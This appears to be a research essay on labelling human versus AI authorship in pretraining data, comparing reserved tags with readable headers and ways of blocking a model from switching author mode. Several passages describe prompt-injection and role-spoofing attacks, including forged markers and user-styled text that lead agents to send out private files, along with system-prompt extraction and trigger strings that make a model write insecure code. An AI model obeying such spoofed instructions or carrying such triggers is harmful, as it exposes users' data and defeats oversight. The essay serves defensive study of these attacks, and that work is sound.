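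A high user score doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the real tag, because the same internal state could encode the tag in a form the probe doesn't detect. The score also depends on the text used to train the probe. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) trained probes on whole conversations of random tokens instead of single messages. These probes were better at detecting fake user messages in tool outputs, and the paper describes the earlier single-message probes as inconsistent.

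### Declaring a role in plain words

A text can also state its source. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings of one fixed instruction, which told an agent to send out a private file, and hid them in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise. Of these, 73 stated a role in plain words, 42 copied other models' chat formats, 67 were small variations on chat formats, and 30 gave no role. The researchers measured the user score on the instruction alone.

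Framings that attributed the instruction to the user made up 24% of all framings but all of the top 5% by user score. Over 1,000 trials, the model complied 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

In a regression that controlled for the role each framing declared, a user score 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of compliance. This is a correlation from one model, and a framing that raises the user score may also make the instruction more effective in other ways. Still, a plain statement of the source changed the same internal measure that a real tag changes. An injected document that claims a human author might affect a predictor similarly, even if the operator's own labels are reserved tags.

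### How models learn the wrong cue

Training doesn't force a model to rely on a tag if something else in the data identifies the role equally well. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system prompt set a task and the user's message was the material to work on, but could also be read as a request. For instance, if the task was to sort questions into fact, opinion and hypothetical, and the user asked what would happen if people lived forever, the model had to output "Hypothetical" instead of answering the question.

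The fine-tuned model resisted many attacks that had worked on the original model. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its output hardly changed. It had learned which kinds of tasks usually appear in a system prompt, and it followed those tasks wherever they appeared.

The researchers then added swapped examples to the training data, so that the type of task no longer identified the role. The retrained model resisted 96% of one set of attacks that try to make it reveal its system prompt, up from 33%.

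Further tests showed that the model now prioritized whatever was nearest the start of the text. Its accuracy on a password-checking test fell from 100% to below 50% when general remarks about being an AI assistant came before the main instruction. Changing only the position numbers attached to the main instruction had a similar effect, so the meaning of the added sentences can't explain the whole drop. Ye and colleagues later found the same reliance on position in their probe scores for the system role, as described earlier.

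Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the tags around the role name by also training their input vectors, without the swapped examples, but resistance to the same attacks rose only from 33% to 35%. Leaving a large gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's message raised resistance to 62%. They suspect that the tags are weak because text in this format is rare in pretraining.

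A model could take the same kind of shortcut with author labels. If most of the AI documents in a training set are answers to questions and most of the human ones are news stories and novels, the model can predict much of the text from its genre. It would then get little training signal about what the tag adds when a person answers a question or an AI writes a novel.

### Models can recognise machine-written prose

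Style can overrule an author tag only if the model can infer the author from style, and next-token training alone seems to teach this. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the works of one of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by the author it was trained on more accurately than text by the others.

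Large models can also distinguish human text from AI text in general. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. The models had no web access and no examples to compare. On more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and attributed the prose of only one of 9,687 English documents written by humans to AI. It performed about as well as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector.

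Language models have only recently become able to identify a document's author reliably from its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o in 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated with general capability (r = 0.94). A more capable predictor is therefore likely to find more evidence against a false "human" label in the text that follows it.

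Models can often name individual writers too. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public. This ability depends on the model having seen the writer's work in training. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers it had rated as unknown to it.

Desai and colleagues ran a test similar to pitting a text's label against its style. A date before 2022 suggests a human author, much as a text header would, and Claude Opus 5.5 cited such dates in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. To find out whether the dates decided the verdict, the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. Three leading models each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,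 a weaker open-weight model, changed 30 of its verdicts on the ideas.

These experiments show that a modern model can extract a great deal of evidence about authorship from a page or two of text. But they tested chat models that were asked a direct question and could reason about it, so they don't show how much a model's guess about the author affects its next word when it is only predicting text.

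### Why reserved ids can matter as well

If style determines the role, the encoding of a forged marker should make little difference. Yet Zhan and colleagues found that reserved ids carried most of a forged marker's force on three of four models. The results are compatible because the two groups varied different things. As a simplification, suppose that a model adds up its evidence for a role:

evidence for a role = evidence from style + evidence from markers

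Zhan and colleagues gave the model the same words each time and changed only the encoding of the markers. Style contributed equally to both versions, so it cancels out of the difference:

(style + reserved ids) − (style + subwords) = reserved ids − subwords

Ye and colleagues changed the text inside genuine tags. Their probes usually recognised neutral web text in tool tags as tool output, but not text in the style of a user. Here the tags cancel out:

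(user-like style + tool tags) − (neutral style + tool tags) = user-like style − neutral style

Each experiment measures one source of evidence, and both sources can be strong in the same model. Real models may not simply add the two together. Qwen3-8B, for example, made much better use of a marker's spelling when it could reason first.

Distance may also contribute. Zhan and colleagues put forged markers right next to the attacker's instruction, while Ye and colleagues put one pair of genuine tags around a whole conversation, so most of the text was far from the opening tag. One group also measured tool calls while the other measured internal states, and Qwen3 was the only model family both groups tested.

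Edelman and colleagues tested both kinds of cue on the same models by asking them whether a snippet came from a tool. In one test, they put text in the style of one role inside another role's genuine tags. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, so style gave no clue, and put fake markers around some of it. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about misleading style but often accepted the fake markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading style. The claim by Ye and colleagues that style overrides tags is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it fits the four models they tested.

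Edelman and colleagues also found that fake markers combined with a user-like request worked on every model they tried, including several closed ones. They assume that these markers reached the models as ordinary text, which nobody outside the companies can check. If they are right, an attacker can still succeed by using other cues, even with safe encoding.

### A "human" tag on text that reads like a machine's

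Suppose an operator puts a genuine "human" tag at the top of a report, pastes in two pages that a chatbot drafted, and has a predictor continue the text. The tag and the text then point to different authors, even though nobody has forged anything.

The earlier odds example treated machine-like text as one piece of evidence. In practice, evidence from style accumulates with length, while the tag appears only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 99 to 1 for a human and that each machine-like token lowers them by 5%:

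odds of a human author after n tokens = 99 × 0.95ⁿ

The odds are about even after 90 tokens, and after 200 they are nearly 290 to 1 in favour of a machine. This calculation overstates how fast the odds shift, because it treats every token as independent evidence, and the tenth use of a favourite phrase reveals less than the first. But a long enough text can still outweigh any tag that was sometimes wrong in training. Repeating the tag would help only if the model treated each copy as new evidence.

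For a chat model, putting style above a genuine role tag is always a mistake, because the software records where each message came from. But a predictor trained on imperfect author labels can predict better by also using style. If some AI documents in its training data were mistakenly tagged "human", the best prediction for a machine-like text with that tag is often more machine-like text.

Even perfect labels wouldn't ensure that a model follows the label over the style. If the "human" tag was always correct in training and human text never resembled a machine's, the model would never have seen the two cues conflict, so it could rely on either one and have the same training loss. Edelman and colleagues explain the errors of chat models similarly, arguing that several rules for identifying a role work equally well on the training data and differ only on unusual inputs.

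An operator also can't tell from the style of the continuation which cue the predictor followed. A person who writes stiff, formulaic prose on page two will probably do so on page three, so a predictor that correctly assumes a human author may still produce text that sounds like a chatbot's. The safety argument depends on whether the content comes from a human point of view. To test that, the operator would need questions that a person and an AI would answer differently, like the one about an earliest memory in the previous section.

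Author labels are ambiguous for text that people write with AI help. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the prose to AI in 81% of cases and the ideas to a human in 99%. A tag with only two values has to label such a document either "human" or "AI". Since the worry about AI authors concerns their aims more than their phrasing, a developer might reasonably label documents by the source of their ideas. Many documents tagged "human" would then have machine-like prose, and the model being trained would have to learn that the tag can still be correct.

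### Training on mismatched cases

These results may understate how well author tags can work. Chat models learn their role tags after pretraining has taught them a great deal about style, and they learn them from conversations in which style and tag nearly always agree. A developer who labels pretraining documents could include many in which the two disagree, such as machine-sounding human text tagged "human" and convincingly human-sounding AI text tagged "AI". The model would then need the tag to predict the text well.

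The most useful examples would start in a misleading style and then depart from it, such as a person's essay that opens with a page of stock phrases and goes on to describe something that happened to its author. A document in which an AI imitates a person perfectly throughout would be less useful, because an "AI" tag would be no more help in predicting the text than a "human" tag. A developer could also join an AI-written opening to a human continuation and use the tag to identify who wrote the continuation.

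Nobody appears to have tested this with author labels in pretraining. Wang and colleagues' swapped examples were a small version of this test for chat roles. The examples corrected the shortcut they were designed for, but the model then relied on position instead.

Edelman and colleagues came closer with a two-layer toy model that went through all the main stages of training. They pretrained it on artificial conversations, 90% of which had no markers. In the rest, ordinary tokens marked the speakers. They then trained it on conversations with reserved markers, and finally on a mix of normal conversations and ones in which a message's content suggested the wrong role.

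Before the final stage, the model identified roles almost perfectly in normal conversations, but content in the wrong style misled it. Fake markers made of ordinary tokens did not mislead it, because it made almost no use of markers of any kind. The final stage taught it to ignore misleading content, but it then began to accept the fake markers because it had learned to look for markers and not that only the reserved ones counted.

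They found a similar lack of transfer in Qwen3.5-27B. Before fine-tuning, both misleading content and fake markers fooled the model completely. One round of fine-tuning on misleading content made it reliable on new examples of that kind. But its accuracy on a few types of fake marker reached at most 36.2%, and its accuracy on imitations of Qwen's own format didn't improve. A separate round of fine-tuning on fake markers worked well against other fake markers but didn't help with misleading content.

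These experiments are a further reason to train on imitation tags written in ordinary subwords as well as on mismatched documents. Edelman and colleagues did not report training one model on both. They accept that such training might solve the problem in future models, but consider it brittle because the model may still learn a rule that fails on the next kind of attack.

An author tag that appears throughout pretraining might work better, since the toy model was trained on reserved markers only after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues found that quality tags had a weaker effect when they were introduced late in training, which also suggests this, but they did not test tags that conflicted with the text.

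The drawback of mismatched training, even if it works, is that the model will also rely on the tag over the prose when the tag is wrong. If an AI-written page receives a "human" tag through a labelling mistake or a failure in the tokenizer's protection, the page's style will no longer do much to correct the error.

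## Do reserved tags generalise as well as readable headers?

A model could learn more easily from a readable header such as "Author: human" than from a reserved tag, which has no meaning until the model is trained on it. A readable header could also let an operator ask for a kind of author that no training label named. In most experiments so far, models learned about as well from meaningless labels as from readable ones, but the only evidence that a label can request something new comes from readable ones.

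### Learning from labels that mean nothing

Gao and colleagues tested whether a model needs to understand its labels by replacing each website's domain name with a random string. All pages from en.wikipedia.org, for example, might carry the label "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The table compares this model with others of the same size, trained on the same amount of text:

| Label on each document | Ten-task average |
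|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Short topic, written by another model | 56.6 |
| Name of the domain if among the most common 2%, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Ending of the domain name, such as "org" | 56.2 |

The random strings did as well as the real names. Scores on individual tests differed by up to 2.2 points, but in both directions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help by grouping related documents, and that the group names don't need to mean anything to the model. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may just organise what it learns better.

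The experiment removed the label's meaning, but these strings were not reserved tags because the model still received them as ordinary subwords.

Other experiments used single tokens with no earlier meaning. Korbak's quality tags and Caswell's tag for machine-translated sentences both worked. Higuchi and colleagues used artificial languages in which the labels got their meaning only from training, and the models predicted text much better with the labels than without them. Gao and colleagues describe an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a special token in front of invented biographies helped a model memorise them.

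In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested new tokens that carried no information. They added five "meta-tokens" to the vocabulary and put the same five in front of 90% of the training sequences. The nine-task average was 47.1, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training and 47.7 for full URLs, so the tokens gave about 40% of the benefit of URLs. The researchers had also put markers around the tokens, but the markers alone left the average at 46.7, the same as ordinary training.

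Every document had the same five tokens, so the tokens carried no information about any particular document. But the model could vary how much attention it gave them as it processed the text. Fan and colleagues found that this attention differed with the document's quality. The model gave the fourth token much less attention in high-quality documents, for example. The researchers found no clear pattern for topic or format. The result shows that a model can use new tokens without an explanation of what they mean, but it doesn't show that a model can learn about an author from them.

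### Faster training is not the same as steering

The scores above measure how much a model learned, but an operator wants an author label to steer the output. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues labelled each document with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. These labels steered the model without speeding up its training.

To measure the steering, the researchers had the model continue 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, with a label such as "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article". GPT-4o then scored each continuation from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The last column uses the method from earlier that exaggerates a label's effect:

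| Model and subject | No label | Label | Exaggerated label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, health | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Trained without labels, health | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| Trained with labels, history | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
| Trained without labels, history | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

The model trained with labels improved much more when the researchers exaggerated the label. But the history label also helped the model that had never trained with one, presumably because it had already learned what kind of text usually follows the words "Topic: History". A reserved tag could not have had this effect without training on the tag.

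This difference limits what the random-string result can show. Gao and colleagues don't report trying to steer the model they trained on random strings. The model would probably respond to the string that stood for Wikipedia, since it had seen that string in front of many Wikipedia pages, but its average score on ten tasks can't confirm this.

### Random text compared with newly trained vectors

Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) made the closest thing to a direct comparison in *UserIdentifier*. They trained models to judge how positive a review or tweet was. This depends partly on who wrote it, because "That is just great!" can be praise from one person and sarcasm from another. They gave each user a fixed sequence of ten random tokens from the ordinary vocabulary and put it before everything that user wrote.

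In one version, the model looked up these tokens in its usual table of input vectors, which it had learned in pretraining. In the other, it looked them up in a separate table that only the identifiers used, and it had to learn those vectors during the new training. The separate vectors resemble reserved tags, because ordinary text has no influence on them. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly:

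| Texts | No identifier | Separate vectors | Ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 45.1 | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 68.3 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Tweets | 84.7 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| Tweets by mostly positive or mostly negative users | 86.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The ordinary vectors did better on all four sets of texts, by 3.6 points on film reviews and by less than one point on the others. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that sharing the vectors lets the model learn about users and their texts together.

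The advantage would probably be smaller for an author tag. The separate vectors had few examples to learn from, because there were only about 136 film reviews per user and the researchers kept a fifth of them out of training, whereas a "human" tag would appear on millions of documents. The models also chose between a few ratings instead of writing text, so these results are weak evidence about steering.

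The identifiers didn't have to be readable. On tweets, real usernames and random tokens both gave 87.1% accuracy. Being easy to tell apart seemed to matter more. On film reviews, ten random digits gave 47.4%, compared with 52.5% for ten tokens from the whole vocabulary. With only ten possible digits, different users' identifiers often had the same digit in the same position. "Author: human" and "Author: AI" also share their first two tokens, while two reserved tags share none, but a model should have no trouble distinguishing only two labels.

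### Applying a random label to new documents

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that random strings used as tags affected how much a model learned from new text. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases in a set of questions and defined the aliases in separate documents. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "qwerty" is a random tag and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra.

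One tag always introduced true definitions and another always introduced false ones. The tags themselves didn't show which was which, so the model could learn this only by comparing the definitions with questions and answers about the same aliases in other documents.

The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, without any questions and answers to check them against. When they asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and it shrank when they made the tags less consistent. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

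If AI-written documents in the training set contain more mistakes than human-written ones, the model may come to learn less from any document with an "AI" author tag. The developer may welcome this, but it could also stop the model from learning accurate information written by an AI.

The researchers also tried a third random tag, which the model had not seen before. The model did better on direct questions about whom an alias referred to with this new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined both stages of training. An unfamiliar string may therefore affect a model in ways its developer can't predict.

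### Asking for something that training never labelled

Suppose a developer has trained a model with HUMAN_TAG and AI_TAG, and an operator now wants text that a person and an AI wrote together. The developer can add a third tag, JOINT_TAG, but its input vector is untrained. Starting from a random vector or the average of existing vectors, as described earlier, would not make the tag stand for joint authorship. If the developer copies HUMAN_TAG's vector instead, the two tags will mean the same thing until further training separates them.

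With text headers, the operator could write "Author: a human and an AI working together". This line may never have appeared in the model's training data, but all of its words have, often in similar combinations.

The URL experiments provide some evidence that this works. CTRL changed the president in its news stories according to the date in an invented CNN address. Gao and colleagues made up a website name for each of their ten tests, such as "factquizmaster" for a test of science facts. They used no trial and error, so they could not have tuned the names to the test questions. In the model trained on URLs, the names produced the half-point gain mentioned earlier. The gain was only a tenth of a point in the model trained without URLs.

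The average score rose by only half a point with invented names. Scores rose by 1.6 points on truthfulness and 1.4 on common-sense questions but fell by 1.5 on easy science questions. With about 1,000 questions per test, this is only weak evidence that invented names help.

Real website names had larger effects. In this experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model no solved examples, so the name at the top was the main clue to what kind of text should follow:

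| Website name in the prompt | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The 6.2-point gain on common-sense questions is too large to be chance, though the 1.1-point drop with 4chan could be. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues credit a gain of this size to the invented "factquizmaster", but their results table shows that it came from the real trivia site. So the strongest result doesn't show that labels work for sources the model never saw in training, because it may have seen pages labelled with the real site's name.

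Developers can still make new requests with reserved tags if they divide the label into parts. With 24 topics and 24 formats, 48 tags are enough for 576 combinations, some of which may be rare or absent in training. An author label could pair a "human" tag with a tag for the decade. But developers can only combine categories they chose in advance, and the experiments on topic and format labels did not test combinations that were missing from training.

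### Dataset names and written instructions

An older experiment on instructions tested how well labels transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a model with 137 billion parameters on a wide range of language tasks and tested it on kinds of task they had left out. They compared three ways of presenting the training examples:

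| Format | Translation example |
|---|---|
| No label | "The dog runs." |
| Dataset name | "[Translation: WMT'14 to French] The dog runs." |
| Instruction | "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" |

The model trained on instructions did substantially better on the unseen tasks than either of the others. The model trained on dataset names did worse whether the researchers tested it with instructions or with the names of the new datasets.

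Dataset names and instructions both contain ordinary words, so comparing them did not test reserved tags. But a dataset name is closer to a tag, because it identifies a collection of examples and only hints at what to do with them. If a short name transfers poorly to a new task, an id with no words would probably do worse.

Wei and colleagues also found that performance on unseen tasks generally improved as they trained on more kinds of task, with no sign of levelling off after seven. A text header might need similar variety. If "human" and "AI" are the only authors in the training headers, the model gets little practice interpreting other descriptions after "Author:". It might respond to "a human and an AI working together" as if the line said only "human". Training on headers that describe many kinds of author would give the operator a better chance of successfully requesting a new kind.

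In 2021, training on readable instructions helped only large models with unfamiliar tasks. Models with eight billion parameters or fewer got worse at them, perhaps because learning the training tasks took up all their capacity. This limit no longer holds. For example, Gao and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to write topic labels from a written instruction.

### When a meaningless label fails

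Fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in situations its training examples didn't cover. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it express hostility to people. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by adding a system prompt that asked for the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then removing the prompt when they tested the model. If the method works, the model behaves badly only when the prompt asks it to.

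This is similar to what a developer wants from an "AI" label, which should keep the habits of AI writers out of text that the model writes as a human. Tan and colleagues compared four prompts on the insecure code:

| System prompt in training | Did it reduce broad misbehaviour? |
|---|---|
| Describes a malicious, evil assistant | Yes |
| Describes a coding assistant whose code often has subtle errors | Yes |
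| Describes a coding assistant, without mentioning errors | No |
| Contains only an arbitrary trigger string | No |

Only prompts that described the behaviour worked. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a prompt already makes the model more likely to produce something like the bad examples, so training on them does less to change how it behaves without the prompt. A meaningless string doesn't have this effect, so training changes the model's behaviour with or without the string.

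But models can learn to associate bad behaviour with a trigger string. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the user's message and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

The results may differ because every training example in the failed test had the string, so nothing in the data showed that the bad code depended on it. The other experiment included examples without the string, which showed the model what to do when it was absent. The researchers don't make this argument, and the two experiments also put the string in different places.

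If this explanation is right, reserved author tags should work in pretraining, where the model sees both human and AI documents with their tags. They would be riskier in fine-tuning on AI documents alone. The model might then adopt the habits of AI writers even in text without the tag, because a new AI tag has no meaning that would explain those habits. The header "Author: AI" would be more likely to confine them to text that carries it.

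Training can also give a meaningless label a meaning before it is used. Tan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer in capital letters when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters, with one of the two names in the prompt.

Training with the name Bob in the prompt taught the model to use capitals but not Spanish when the name was absent, and worked about as well as explicitly stating that the model always speaks Spanish. Training with the name Alice should have taught it Spanish without the capitals, but worked much less well than a direct statement about capitals. With Alice, the average log-probability of an ordinary Spanish answer levelled off at about −5, a probability of roughly 0.7%. A learned association can therefore sometimes replace a readable description,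 but less reliably.

### What the words bring with them

The associations that make a header useful for new requests can also have effects that the developer didn't choose. Language models are trained on a lot of science fiction, which often features dangerous AIs. "Author: AI" might therefore make a model write like a fictional robot, even if none of the documents labelled that way were written like that. Training on those documents would correct the association in the situations they cover, but the association might still affect what the model writes in other situations.

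The words in a label can leak into a model's output, as they did in a model trained with URLs. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues gave the model Reddit's address and asked it to continue "Paris is known for". It described a community of actors who re-enact French films and said the community was called "REDdit". Under a label for personal blogs about fashion and beauty, it explained that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". The researchers had amplified the labels' effects in both cases. A model with a "human" header might similarly write about being human when the operator only wanted human-like writing.

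Small changes in wording can matter too. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts that mentioned malice almost completely prevented the broad misbehaviour, while prompts that mentioned only evil were somewhat less effective. A developer would have to choose among "human", "person", "written by people" and many other phrases without knowing how each would affect the model.

Wording related to a label can also bring back behaviour the label was meant to contain. After Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a protective prompt, a different prompt about the security of its code, which no training example had used, could still make it misbehave more broadly. An "AI" header could have the same weakness, since a passing mention of AI in a document might produce some of the header's effect, whereas a reserved tag has no synonyms that could appear in ordinary text.

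Some website names influence even a model that has never trained with headers. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's domain name at the start of texts, toxicity fell in both the ordinary model and the model trained on URLs, but it fell further in the second. A developer who chooses a readable header therefore starts with the model's existing associations with those words and can only adjust them.

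A reserved tag avoids these associations, but the model still has to learn what the tag refers to. If nearly all human documents in the training set are older than the AI documents, HUMAN_TAG could come to mean "written before 2022". The tag would work on familiar text, but a request for a human's report on events in 2030 might produce a dated one. The word "human" in a header helps indicate the intended meaning. A developer using reserved tags would have to convey it through the data, for example by including plenty of recent human documents.

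### How to compare the two kinds for authorship

None of these experiments compares reserved tags with readable headers as labels for human and AI authors. A study that did would have to separate the effect of a label's meaning from the effect of giving it its own token. The researchers could train five models on the same documents, in the same order, with different labels:

| Version | Human documents | AI documents |
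|---|---|---|
| Reserved tags | HUMAN_TAG | AI_TAG |
| Random strings | "qv7rk2" | "zt4mw9" |
| Readable headers | "Author: human" | "Author: AI" |
| Swapped headers | "Author: AI" | "Author: human" |
| No labels | None | None |

The random strings would reach the model as ordinary subwords, like Gao's scrambled URLs. They make it possible to divide the difference between readable headers and reserved tags into two parts:

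readable − reserved = (readable − random) + (random − reserved)

The first part measures the effect of the words' meaning, and the second measures the effect of using several ordinary subwords instead of a single dedicated token. The swapped headers would show how well training can override the words' usual meaning. If the model wrote like a person under "Author: AI" on familiar topics but like a machine on unfamiliar ones, the old associations of "AI" would still be influencing it.

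All the labels should have the same number of tokens, because the meta-tokens improved scores without carrying any information. The researchers could add meaningless reserved tokens after each tag to make the lengths equal. They should also remove copies of the headers and random strings that occur naturally in the rest of the training text. Otherwise the reserved tags could do better simply because they appear nowhere else.

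The simplest test would use the margin from the earlier proposal, which compares the probabilities of a human continuation and an AI continuation. All the labels will probably do well on the kinds of document that had them in training. Harder tests would show whether they generalise:

- **A missing genre.** The researchers leave all AI-written fiction out of training and then ask for a story with the "AI" label. They compare the result with real AI-written stories.
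- **A new type of author.** They ask for text by a human and an AI together. The readable header gets no examples, while new reserved tags get 0, 100 or 10,000 labelled documents. This would show how many examples a tag needs to match a description in words.
- **Unwanted associations.** They count how often text with the "AI" label mentions robots or threats to people, and compare this with what AIs actually wrote in response to the same prompts.

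The study would be expensive but feasible. Training one of Gao's models, which has 1.6 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens of text took 1,536 GPU-hours on H100s, or two days on 32 chips. Training all five versions three times, to measure the variation between runs, would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, or 30 days on 32 chips.

Testing much smaller models would be cheaper but could be misleading, because model size affected the results in both Krasheninnikov's and Wei's experiments. If a small model failed to interpret a new header, a larger one might still succeed.

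## Can the model itself switch to another author, and can that be prevented?

A model that has learned to predict author labels can also write one. Suppose an operator puts HUMAN_TAG at the top of a prompt and asks for a magazine article about chatbots. At the point where a journalist would paste in a chatbot's answer, the model could generate AI_TAG and continue as an AI.

How often the model generates a new author label depends on its training. If the loss covered the tags and they appeared only at the start of documents, the model will mostly predict a tag where a new document seems about to begin. If tags also appeared inside documents, it may predict one anywhere. Leaving the tags out of the loss makes the model very unlikely to generate a reserved tag, because the tag is then never a target in training. That doesn't work for a text header, because the model has to be able to write the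 words in it.

Even a small chance of generating AI_TAG at each step adds up over a long text. If the chance is 0.1% per step, the model has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of generating it at least once in 1,000 tokens.

### Blocking a tag

The software can set a tag's probability to zero before it picks the next token. The remaining probabilities must still add up to 1, so it divides each of them by what is left:

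new p(token) = p(token) / (1 − p(tag))

With made-up numbers, blocking AI_TAG changes the probabilities like this:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| " the" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| " a" | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| AI_TAG | 0.20 | 0 |
| " my" | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The ordinary tokens keep their relative probabilities, so " the" is still five times as likely as " my". An operator who wants to discourage a tag without banning it can lower its score. Subtracting 3 from the score of AI_TAG in this example would reduce its probability from 20% to about 1.2%.

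Blocking works less well when the model gives a switch a high probability. If AI_TAG has a probability of 99%, the software has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 1%, so the text continues in a very unlikely way. It may be better to stop generating there than to continue.

When generating text in their experiments on toxicity and personal information, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both quality tags to zero after the opening good tag. For Python code, they blocked only the bad tag, so the model could write the good tag before each new line, and they removed these tags afterwards. An operator who repeats an author tag throughout a document would also have to choose between blocking all author tags and blocking only those of other authors.

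### Reading the probability before blocking it

Software can also record a tag's probability before setting it to zero, as Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, suggests in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. The record would show how close the model came to switching at every token, including when a hostile prompt was pushing it to. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) does something similar with chat models, which learn to start each response with either a "refuse" or a "respond" token. The operator can use the probability of the "refuse" token as a measure of confidence and set a threshold for it.

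The reading is useful only if the training data had tags in the right places. If AI_TAG appeared only at the top of documents, its probability in the middle of a page mostly reflects whether a new document is about to start. Suppose instead that the developer inserted AI_TAG at a random 5% of positions in AI documents and never in human ones. An ideal model would then predict

p(AI_TAG) = 0.05 × P(AI author | text so far)

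so a reading of 2% would mean that it gave an AI author a probability of 40%.

Blocking interferes with this reading, because the absence of tags is also evidence. Only 0.6% of 100-token stretches from an AI document would contain no tag (0.95¹⁰⁰), so if the software blocks the tag for 100 tokens, an ideal model becomes much more confident that the author is human. This helps keep the output human, but it also makes the model more likely to mistake an untagged web page by an AI for a person's work.

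A text header has no single probability to read. The chance of "Author: AI" is a product of three predictions:

p("Author") × p(":" | "Author") × p(" AI" | "Author:")

With invented values of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.9%. Only the first factor is available at the current step. The software has to run the model further to get the other two, and the result covers only one wording. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes the same difficulty with refusals. Without a special token, researchers have to list openings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" by hand and add up their probabilities. A list for AI authors would need "Written by a chatbot", the names of the chatbots and the equivalents in other languages.

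Blocking a header is even harder. Banning the word "Author" would prevent the model from writing about authors, and banning " AI" after "Author:" would still allow "Author: a language model". The software could search the finished text for a list of known headers, delete any it found and generate that part again, but it would miss headers worded differently.

### Dearnaley's three modes

Dearnaley's 2024 essay, *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, builds a complete scheme around blocking. Its training text has three modes: a human, an AI, and a human whom an AI is quoting. Four single-token tags mark the changes between them, here called AI_START, AI_END, QUOTE_START and QUOTE_END. Human text is the default and needs no tag. Only four changes are allowed:

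| Current mode | Tag | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Human | AI_START | AI |
| AI | QUOTE_START | Human quoted by an AI |
| Human quoted by an AI | QUOTE_END | AI |
| AI | AI_END | Human |

When the model is in use, the software puts AI_START at the beginning, so generation starts in AI mode. The software keeps track of the mode and blocks every tag that the table doesn't allow, such as a second AI_START. If the model generates AI_END, the software stops generation. The model can therefore learn from human text in training without ever generating text in human mode.

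The quotation tags let the AI quote people. If the AI had to leave its own mode for each quotation, the software would stop every time. In the training text, the AI ends a quotation before the speaker reveals anything dangerous, summarises the rest, and comments on any bad behaviour.

Dearnaley also considers letting the model continue in human mode and having the surrounding software ignore that text. He warns that the text would stay in the model's context and could corrupt what the model later writes as an AI.

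The scheme would be expensive because the training set is synthetic. Dearnaley estimated in 2024 that a model with human-level abilities would need about a quadrillion tokens, which would cost around $40 billion to generate and check. He later suggested that tagging a small fraction of the data might be enough.

### Holding a predictor in human mode

Dearnaley can rely on AI mode because every AI in his training data is well behaved. If the AI text came from the web, a cautious operator would keep the predictor in human mode instead.

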